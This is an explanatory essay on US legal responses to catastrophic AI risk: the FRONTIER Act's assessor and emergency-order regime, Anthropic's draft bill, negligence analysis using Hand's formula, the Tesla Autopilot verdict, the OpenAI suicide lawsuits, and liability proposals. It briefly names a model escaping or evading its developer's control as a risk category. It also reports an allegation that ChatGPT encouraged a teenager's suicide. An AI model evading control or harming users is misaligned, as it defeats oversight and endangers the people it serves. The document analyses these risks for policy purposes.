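Several federal proposals, none yet law, would go further than the Illinois audits by having someone outside the company judge the risk itself. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, whose coverage thresholds appeared earlier. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

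### Weighing benefits against catastrophes

Under the US House of Representatives bill, a very large developer would have to hire an outside assessor licensed by the Department of Commerce. The assessor would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The level would be acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each.

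The obvious way to apply this test is to compare expected values. The assessor would multiply each possible benefit by its probability, do the same for each catastrophe that could still happen despite the safeguards, and compare the totals. Suppose a model is expected to produce $40 billion of benefits a year and has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes easily.

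A fixed limit on risk can give the opposite answer. If the limit were a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, this model's risk would be ten times the limit. A second model, with benefits of only $50 million and a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same pandemic, would be well within the limit but would fail the FRONTIER test, because its expected loss is $100 million.

There is a good argument for counting benefits, because a fixed limit could block a model that would save far more people than it endangered. The law of recklessness also excuses some risks with a good enough justification. But counting benefits would require the assessor to estimate much more than a fixed limit does. If the estimated probability of the pandemic in the first example could be ten times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion, so the model might pass or fail.

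The result also depends on whether the benefit is measured against existing models. If they already provide 95% of the first model's benefits, that model adds only $2 billion, which is less than the expected loss. The bill doesn't specify whether to count the whole benefit or only the addition, how to compare deaths with money, or whether the developer's profits can offset dangers to people who never use the model.

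The test also compares total benefits with total risks, whereas Hand's formula applies to each precaution that someone left out. A developer could skip a $1 million filter that would have removed most of the danger and still pass if the benefits were large enough.

The bill is more specific about which risks count. It uses the same casualty and damage figures as California's law, and the model would have to contribute to the harm in one of a few ways, such as helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Information that anyone can find elsewhere doesn't count, unless the other source is also a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore couldn't excuse dangerous information merely by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot provides it. The developer might still try that argument about weapons, because the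 clause on weapons covers only assistance that is "not publicly available".

Assessors would design much of the assessment method themselves. To get a licence, an assessor would submit a plan with its benchmarks and procedures, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find every part adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments. Two assessors who met those requirements could still weigh the same benefits differently, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

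### After a model fails

An assessor would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have to explain within 14 days what it would do about any recommended corrections, and the assessor would have to give an opinion within seven days on whether that was enough. The developer would also have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment.

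However, the bill doesn't expressly prohibit a developer from using or releasing a model that fails the test. Its penalties of up to $1 million a day apply to a developer that has no assessor, withholds information or misses a report, but not to one whose model has risks that outweigh its benefits. The Under Secretary might close some of this gap by issuing regulations on when corrective action is mandatory. Otherwise, the government can stop a model only if the catastrophic risk is imminent, which is a second and stricter test.

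### How an emergency order would work

An assessor who found that a failing model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could also act without a referral, and against any frontier developer, including those too small to need an assessor. An emergency order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use, or restrict it to certain users or purposes. The order would normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one.

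The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before it was issued, the developer would get notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to respond, unless the Secretary explained in writing why the danger left no time for this. In that case, the chance to fix the problem would come promptly after the order.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide by 10 April. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on 15 April, so a decision on 10 April leaves only five days to replace it with a final order. A final order requires a full written finding and lasts 90 days.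 The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Several of these steps could correct a false alarm. A developer could use the hearing to show that officials had misread a test. It could also apply to the Secretary to rescind the order, and would get an answer within 14 days. The Secretary would have to rescind an order once the risk was no longer imminent. The chance to fix the problem is less useful for correcting a false alarm, because a developer might add an unnecessary safeguard just to get back to work.

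A weakness of the hearing is that the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would review the Secretary's own order. Except on constitutional grounds, a judge could not normally review the order until it became final. Even then, the federal district court in Washington could overturn it only if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". Under this standard, a court generally checks whether an official had a reasonable basis for a decision, rather than deciding the question itself. Filing a lawsuit would not suspend the order.

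The time limits are probably a better protection, because they end an order without anyone having to admit a mistake. But they also end justified orders. If the Secretary needed 50 days to prove that a model was dangerous, the provisional order would lapse on day 45, and the Secretary could not issue another without materially different facts. The developer could then resume work on a model that officials still had good reason to fear.

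A developer that violated an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. These orders would be the only way the government, including the President, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could presumably still ask for a voluntary delay, as they did with GPT-5.6 in June 2026.

### What "imminent" would mean

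The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a risk can be present long before any harm occurs.

Suppose a developer keeps a model's weights on badly protected servers, and the model could give a small team decisive help with a biological weapon. Officials estimate a 1 in 10 chance that somebody will steal the weights in the next six months. The theft could happen tomorrow, but the thieves would then need eight months to make and use the weapon.

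On a broad reading of "imminent", the Secretary could act at once, because a foreseeable and material risk already exists. But every existing catastrophic risk is "present" in this sense, so "imminent" would add nothing, and courts usually avoid readings that make a word redundant. Requiring the attack itself to be close seems too narrow, because the bill makes advance notice the normal procedure and its drafters must have expected some imminent risks to leave time for notice.

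The narrow reading would also make the power nearly useless in this case. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not stop thieves who already had a copy and could not recall weights the developer had published.

It would make more sense to consider how soon the last good chance to prevent the harm will pass. By that measure the theft risk is imminent now, even though the attack is not. If the danger is misuse of a model that runs on the company's own servers, officials can wait a little longer, because the company can still cut off later attackers, though it can't take back help it has already given. The definition allows this interpretation but doesn't require it, so the outcome of the first dispute might depend on whether it is accepted.

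Even if the Secretary could act in time, the bill might not allow the right remedy. It lists storage among the activities that can create catastrophic risk, but emergency orders apply only to development, release and internal use. The Secretary could suspend use of the model until the developer improved its security, but the weights might stay on the same servers in the meantime.

### When an assessor misses a danger

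An assessor might also approve a model that should have failed. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the assessor showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out. This would give assessors a reason to report doubts, perhaps including unfounded ones. But developers would choose their assessors, so one that reported too many doubts might lose customers.

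The Under Secretary could revoke a licence before any catastrophe happened, but somebody would have to discover the mistake first. To help with this, the bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier result or after a safety incident. Unlike California's law, it would count a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. An assessor would have seven days to report learning that its earlier approval was no longer valid.

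Victims of a catastrophe would have much less recourse against the assessor. If the assessor held a licence at the time of the assessment, they could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The bill borrows its definition of wilful misconduct from a federal public health law, under which it is harder to prove than recklessness. A licensed assessor that recklessly approved a dangerous model could therefore lose its licence but would owe the victims nothing. If the catastrophe was a cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property without injuring anyone, the owners could not sue the assessor even for wilful misconduct.

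There are reasons to cap an assessor's liability, but they hardly justify removing it for reckless work. Supporters of the immunity could argue that few firms would accept this work if one mistake could bankrupt them, and that no assessor could pay for a catastrophe anyway. The immunity doesn't extend to the developer.

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under this draft, the Department of Commerce would have to petition a federal court for an order, rather than issue one itself, and show that a risk was foreseeable and imminent (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The required level of harm is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

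The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or outside evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that anyway, but an instruction that mentions only the harm of blocking could still affect a close case.

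The two proposals also differ in who bears the risk of delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to stop for weeks before a judge could consider whether the order was a mistake, while Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model in use until the court ruled. Anthropic's approach would better protect a company against an official who used safety as a pretext. Hashim thinks Anthropic proposed it for that reason, and describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch". That fear is reasonable, but a temporary suspension would do less harm than a possible catastrophe, so it makes sense to suspend first and hold the hearing quickly.

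Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence, and they would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The developer could pay them as long as the amount didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The department could never set standards for them, so only Congress could respond if he is right.

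Hashim does say that some of the draft's provisions improve on the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Both proposals would override state laws like California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would leave in place laws that don't single out AI developers, so California could probably continue its case against OpenAI under older statutes. Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model.

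Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other objections. In the remarks Hashim reports, he did not commit the company to supporting licensing for evaluators or letting the department act before a court does.

### A duty of care and a floor for the states

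In September 2026, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chairman Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different approach. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the proposal would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

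The senators were also considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products, according to Rozen's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A duty to take reasonable steps could apply to the developer who skipped the $1 million filter, because even a very useful model would not excuse skipping a cheap precaution. But Rozen could not establish what would count as "reasonable", and the stricter bills in California and New York failed partly over the same question.

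The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). The committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, later released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. She had earlier called for scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models.

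On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, penalise violations, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger". "Immediate" sounds narrower than "present or impending", and it would be hard to say whether the theft example meets it. Unlike the other proposals, this one would let states adopt stricter rules. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a press release from Jacobs's office, describes the bill as forthcoming, and the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

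### The White House and the calendar

President Donald Trump has shown little interest in signing any of these proposals. On 14 September he said existing powers were adequate for regulating and prosecuting technology companies. Later that month he called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it by September.

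On 29 September, Trump announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord to "self-police", with internal and external reviews of the technology (AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026)). House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

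Johnson's position is a problem for the FRONTIER Act because the bill has to pass the House. After the breach of Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam had hoped a committee would take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If the bill hasn't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

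## How would a court judge a developer's care after harm?

Because no federal statute is in force, people hurt by a frontier model would mostly have to sue under state tort law. To win a negligence claim, they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused their injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Suppose a developer runs every test its safety framework requires but decides against another round of testing that would have cost $20 million. A year after the release, someone uses the model to make a biological weapon. The attack kills 300 people and does $10 billion of harm in all, and the victims' families sue the developer.

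### Duty and damage

A court would presume that the developer owed a duty of care because it created a risk of physical harm. The developer would reply that the attacker caused the deaths. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is to excuse a defendant from liability for someone else's misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. A company that has published a threshold for biological weapons could hardly claim that such misuse was unforeseeable.

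The families might still lose at this stage. Some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such suits were undesirable or too hard to administer. Each state has its own tort law, so the same attack could support a claim in one state but not in another.

Foreseeability would be harder to show if the model had acted on its own. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue that an AI agent's independence hides the link between a human decision and the harm. They want courts to examine how the system works, including its safety design, as evidence of how careful the people behind it were.

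Damage would be easy to establish here, because tort law plainly covers death and destroyed property. It covers harms such as election interference much less well. Judges also sometimes limit liability because it would be "enormous", which could greatly affect the 300 families.

### What a reasonable developer does

To decide whether the developer breached its duty, a court would probably start with what other developers do. The leading case on the limits of that approach is *The T.J. Hooper*, which Judge Learned Hand decided in 1932.

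In March 1928, a gale off New Jersey sank two coal barges that a pair of tugs were towing from Virginia to New York. Radio forecasts had warned of bad weather and other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers. Their owners could say this was normal, since only one coastal line routinely supplied its tugs with receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held them responsible. He reasoned that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission."

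Breaking with industry custom therefore hurts a defendant more than following it helps. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but that a company that followed them can still lose. If two competitors had run the extra round of tests, our developer's failure to run it would weigh heavily against it. If none had, the families could argue that the whole industry was lagging and cite the low grades that Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave to every company's framework.

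The families would also try to show that the developer broke a law. When a defendant has violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Our developer followed its framework, so it probably didn't violate California's SB 53. If it had skipped a test it had promised, a court would have to decide whether SB 53 is meant to protect potential victims or mainly to inform the public. The developer could cite its compliance as evidence of care, but compliance is not normally a complete defence.

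Courts usually treat a company's own policies as evidence of what the company thought was careful, but not as the legal standard. SB 53 already gives companies a reason to promise little, and they would have even more reason if their policies set the standard.

Internal records may hurt a developer's case more, because they can show what managers knew, and knowledge is usually the hardest part of recklessness to prove. The new Illinois law will add to these records. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for employees' reports and give officers and directors a summary every quarter. A director who had received a summary describing the danger would find it hard to deny knowing about it.

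Both sides would hire experts to interpret the evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that many of the best-qualified researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies they would have to assess.

### Whether the tests were worth $20 million

Under Hand's formula, the answer depends on how much the extra tests would have reduced the risk. If they would have cut the chance of the attack by 0.3 percentage points, they would have saved

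0.003 × $10 billion = $30 million

in expectation, so skipping them was negligent. If they would have cut it by only 0.1 points, they would have saved $10 million, and skipping them was reasonable. The break-even point is 0.2 points.

Nobody has measured this probability. An expert for the families might estimate 0.3 and an expert for the developer 0.1, both in good faith, and settling the disagreement by experiment would require releasing the model in many copies of the world. The families have the burden of proof, so if the jury can't choose between the experts, the developer should win. But hindsight could make the higher figure seem more plausible to the jurors.

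The burden is uncertain too. Suppose the tests would also have delayed the release by a month, costing the company and its customers another $30 million. The burden would then be $50 million, the break-even point would rise to 0.5 points, and skipping the tests would be reasonable even on the families' estimate. People can also disagree about how much of the company's lost profit should count as a burden.

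In practice, a judge would usually ask the jurors what a reasonable company would have done, without giving them a formula. They would still have to weigh the same quantities, though less explicitly.

### Whether the tests would have prevented the attack

The families would also have to show that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had run the tests. This depends on a different number from the one that decides breach.

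Suppose the tests would have cut the chance of an attack from 0.5% to 0.2%. They would have prevented three in five such attacks, so the missing tests probably made the difference. Now suppose they would have cut it from 2% to 1.7%. The reduction is the same 0.3 percentage points and the developer was just as careless. But the tests would have prevented only about one attack in seven, so the families would lose on the ordinary standard of proof.

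So a developer with a very dangerous model could have a better defence on causation than one with a safer model. Courts have loosened the standard in some areas, such as medical cases where a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of survival, but the families couldn't be sure a court would do the same for them.

Plaintiffs would also have to show that this model helped cause the attack. The attacker might have used several companies' models, as well as textbooks and help from friends. If another model would have given the same help, the developer could argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

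### The verdict against Tesla

Courts have decided hardly anything about general-purpose models. The closest guide so far is *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he looked down and reached for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

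Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for "reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter". Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom concluded that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and increase its profit (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025). Her order cited federal crash investigators' recommendation, made years before the crash, that Tesla restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. According to an expert for the victims, Tesla could have used the car's location data to do this, and at least two other manufacturers had already restricted their systems.

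That ruling let the jury consider the question but did not find that Tesla was reckless. Still, it suggests that someone suing an AI developer would look for a specific warning, a feasible fix, and a competitor that had already adopted something similar. System cards and outside reviews now supply many such warnings.

Tesla relied on a Florida appeals court's decision in another Autopilot case. That court had called the system "state-of-the-art" and rejected punitive damages. Bloom replied that it had ruled at an earlier stage, without similar evidence of what Tesla knew and could have done.

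Two of her other rulings would matter to AI cases. She excluded the same expert's opinion that it was risky to sell cars with "beta" software, because he had not explained why the label made a car more dangerous. An expert who testified that a developer released a model too early would have to explain what longer testing would have found. She also dismissed a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because the victims had not relied on Tesla's statements. The families in our example probably never read the developer's safety report, so a false statement in it might not give them a claim for negligent misrepresentation.

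Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which also includes the Chamber's objection to any duty to adopt "non-standard" safety features. Hand had to consider much the same objection because radio receivers were non-standard in 1928, though his case did not involve punitive damages.

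The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law centre supporting Tesla, argues that a manufacturer which meets industry standards should not have to pay punitive damages. It adds that the plaintiffs tried the case only under strict liability, so the jury made no specific findings about how blameworthy Tesla was. Florida's statute weakens this second point, because it separately requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence before a jury can award punitive damages. The first point could matter a great deal for AI, because a handful of companies set the standards for frontier models. If meeting those standards ruled out punitive damages, the companies would largely decide for themselves what counts as reckless.

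Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also wants the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla. If the court won't do that, the states want it to cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The suits against OpenAI are at a much earlier stage. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and has argued that the teenager misused the product.

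In February 2026 a judge grouped *Raine* with 11 other suits and paused them until a coordinating judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the grouping, which the Raine family opposed. Lawyers for other plaintiffs told the court that OpenAI had released ChatGPT "without reasonable safety testing and guardrails" and failed to warn users of the dangers.

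By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October.

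In April, a federal judge also let a related case proceed over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the ruling was about whether the case overlapped too much with those in state court. None of these procedural rulings decides whether OpenAI tested carelessly.

If *Raine* reaches a trial, the family would have to prove that OpenAI cut its testing short, that a reasonable company would have tested for longer, and that the longer tests would probably have led OpenAI to change the model in a way that prevented the death. Evidence that staff had planned tests of long, emotional conversations and then dropped them would help prove the last two points. A rushed schedule alone would be much weaker evidence that longer testing would have prevented the death.

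The plaintiffs also argue that ChatGPT is a defective product, which could let them win without proving negligence. Van der Merwe and colleagues wrote in 2024 that courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies in that case agreed to settle in January 2026. Most viable tort claims settle, which is one reason courts may take years to establish what a careful AI developer has to do.

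### When the harm is larger than the company

So far the example has assumed that the developer can pay $10 billion. If it is worth only $4 billion, its owners can't lose more than that. For them, cutting the chance of the attack by 0.3 percentage points saves 0.003 × $4 billion, or $12 million. The tests cost $20 million, so the company does better by skipping them, even though they would save society $30 million. Making the company strictly liable wouldn't help, because it still couldn't pay.

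Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that when a model causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for, the court should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct might have caused. This would collect, in advance, some of the money that the company could not pay after a catastrophe. Weil would drop the usual requirement of recklessness, because the aim is to make the company bear the expected cost of its risks, whether or not it deserves punishment.

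Suppose that weak containment creates a 1 in 10 chance of an accident that does $50 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million, and the company would pay almost none of it. If the court added $1 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, the company would expect to pay

0.1 × $1 billion = $100 million

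and would have a reason to fix the containment before either event happened.

One objection is that companies would learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. They might block a few embarrassing uses and leave the containment as weak as before. Weil accepts this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. That makes sense, but the court would then have another quantity to estimate. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000, the right award in the example would be $100 million, and no jury could easily tell the two cases apart.

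Weil's award also faces a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and Weil's award here is 20 times. The award against Tesla is a little under five times its share of the compensation, and it is already being challenged. The Supreme Court has sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have occurred, which would help Weil, but applying that reasoning to a trillion-dollar catastrophe that never happened would extend it a long way.

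Weil also wants developers to carry insurance, with the required amount rising as their models become more dangerous, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk he gave in February. Insurance would make more money available to victims. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that if developers rely on their own estimates of risk, the most confident ones will release the most, even if their confidence is unfounded. Insurance might also address this problem, because an insurer would have to make its own estimate. But insurers usually cap their coverage, and they may refuse to cover a risk this large and uncertain.

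Van der Merwe and colleagues conclude that tort law should support regulation and fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees because he thinks liability addresses the central problem more directly. Weil's argument is stronger where companies cause accidents large enough to reveal a danger but small enough for them to pay for. If a catastrophe comes without such an accident first, courts will have had no case in which to award the punitive damages he proposes.

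### Three rules for the same accident

Legislatures could replace ordinary negligence with a rule that is easier on developers or one that is harder.

The easier rule for developers comes from SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. The bill would shield a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. They must also happen through either a weapon of mass destruction or a model that commits what would be a crime without meaningful human involvement. To qualify for the shield, the developer would normally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the release, and publish a report on the model. The bill sets no minimum for how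 safe the protocol must be.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes the stricter rule. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would declare the development and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers would be strictly liable for harm that killed at least 100 people, injured at least 500, did more than $1 billion of property damage or seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They couldn't defend themselves by saying the model had acted unexpectedly. Frontier developers that had contributed to the model would be liable together, so victims could collect the full amount from any of them.

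The table shows how each rule would apply to the biological attack, assuming that the developer published the required documents and that the tests would probably have prevented the attack.

| What the skipped $20 million of tests would have saved | Ordinary negligence | SB 3444 | Future of Life Institute's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million (0.1 points) | Not liable | Not liable | Liable |
| $30 million (0.3 points) | Liable | Not liable | Liable |
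| $300 million (3 points), and managers knew it | Liable | Probably liable, as reckless | Liable |

The middle row matters most because it covers a developer that was careless but not reckless. Under SB 3444, the families would get nothing. The bill's threshold would also have a strange effect. If the attack had killed 99 people, injured nobody else and done little property damage, the families could sue for ordinary negligence, but with one more death they could not. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the hundredth death would instead mean they no longer had to prove negligence.

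OpenAI at first supported SB 3444, saying the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). The better argument for a safe harbour is based on the break-even point of 0.2 points. A developer can publish and follow a protocol, but it can't know whether a jury will place an unmeasured probability above or below that point.

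Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law doesn't usually require proof that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities acted intentionally or recklessly. Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". Van der Merwe and colleagues had warned in 2024 that even conditional shields reduce the incentive to do more than the conditions require, and the bill's conditions require very little.

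The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability on the ground that victims can't prove carelessness when the developer keeps the evidence inside its laboratory. There is also an economic argument that a company that will pay for the harm in any case, and can afford to, has a reason to run the tests if they save $30 million and to skip them if they save $10 million. The company would weigh the tests' cost against the savings itself, with better information than a jury, and no court would have to decide whether the tests were worth running.

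The opposing argument is that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models. If they had to pay for all the catastrophic harm, they might withhold a model that would do far more good than damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this danger is greater under strict liability than under negligence. The model bill doesn't require insurance, so a $4 billion company would still have only $4 billion to pay with, unless another developer shared the liability. Victims would also still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

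SB 3444 appears to have failed. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows it still in committee in late March, with a deadline of 24 April. Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026) reports that in May OpenAI told the state senate it did "not support the liability safe harbor" and that some people had mistaken its silence on that provision for an endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both instead backed SB 315, which requires audits. It passed both houses on 29 May, and Cunningham became a co-sponsor the same day, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

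The Future of Life Institute published its bill in July as a template, which has no force until a legislature adopts it. Law360 reported that a U.S. House Democrat released a draft bill in October that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. For now, the families in the example would have to rely on existing tort law. Unless they could show a product defect, their case would probably depend on whether a jury accepted the figure of 0.1 or 0.3.

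## How does an unclear legal standard change what companies do?

A developer that can't tell whether a jury would accept 0.1 or 0.3 still has to decide how much testing to pay for. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) models this choice for a company that cares only about its expected profit. It finds that uncertainty can make the company too careful or not careful enough, even if courts are right on average.

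### How the company chooses

The company adds the cost of its precautions to the damages it expects to pay:

company's cost = C + p × q × D

C is the cost of care, p is the chance of harm, q is the chance that a court holds the company liable if harm occurs, and D is the damages. Taking more care raises C but lowers p and q.

Suppose the harm would cost $100 million and the company can take low, medium or high care. The total cost to society leaves out q, because somebody bears the harm whether or not the company has to pay.

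| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Total cost to society | Company's cost if courts clearly require medium care | Company's cost if q is 100%, 90%, 5% | Company's cost if q is 25%, 20%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 4% | 6 | 2 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| High | 5 | 2% | 7 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 |

Medium care is best for society, and the company takes it if everyone knows that courts require medium care and no more.

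If courts are demanding and hard to predict, as in the second-to-last column, high care costs the company least. It spends an extra 3 to reduce expected harm to society by 2, because doing so also removes nearly all its risk of liability. The company takes low care if courts are lenient, as in the last column, because it expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm.

The excess caution comes from the drop in q, the chance of liability, from 90% to 5%. If high care also carried a 90% chance of liability, it would cost the company 6.8, more than medium care. So a developer has most reason to overspend on precautions that sharply improve its chances in court, which may not be the ones that most reduce the harm.

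Calfee and Craswell show that risk aversion pushes companies further towards taking too much care. If courts are right on average, companies are most likely to take too little care when proper care would remove almost all of the danger. Schwartz (1998) concludes in *Legal Error (Proofs)* that companies usually take too much care unless courts' decisions vary a great deal.

These results assume that a careless company pays for all the harm, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. Schwartz describes an objection from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan, who imagines a cricket ground with a ten-foot fence. A court wrongly decides that the fence should have been eleven feet high. If the owner has to pay only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, and the extra foot costs more than those injuries, the owner will keep the ten-foot fence despite the court's mistake.

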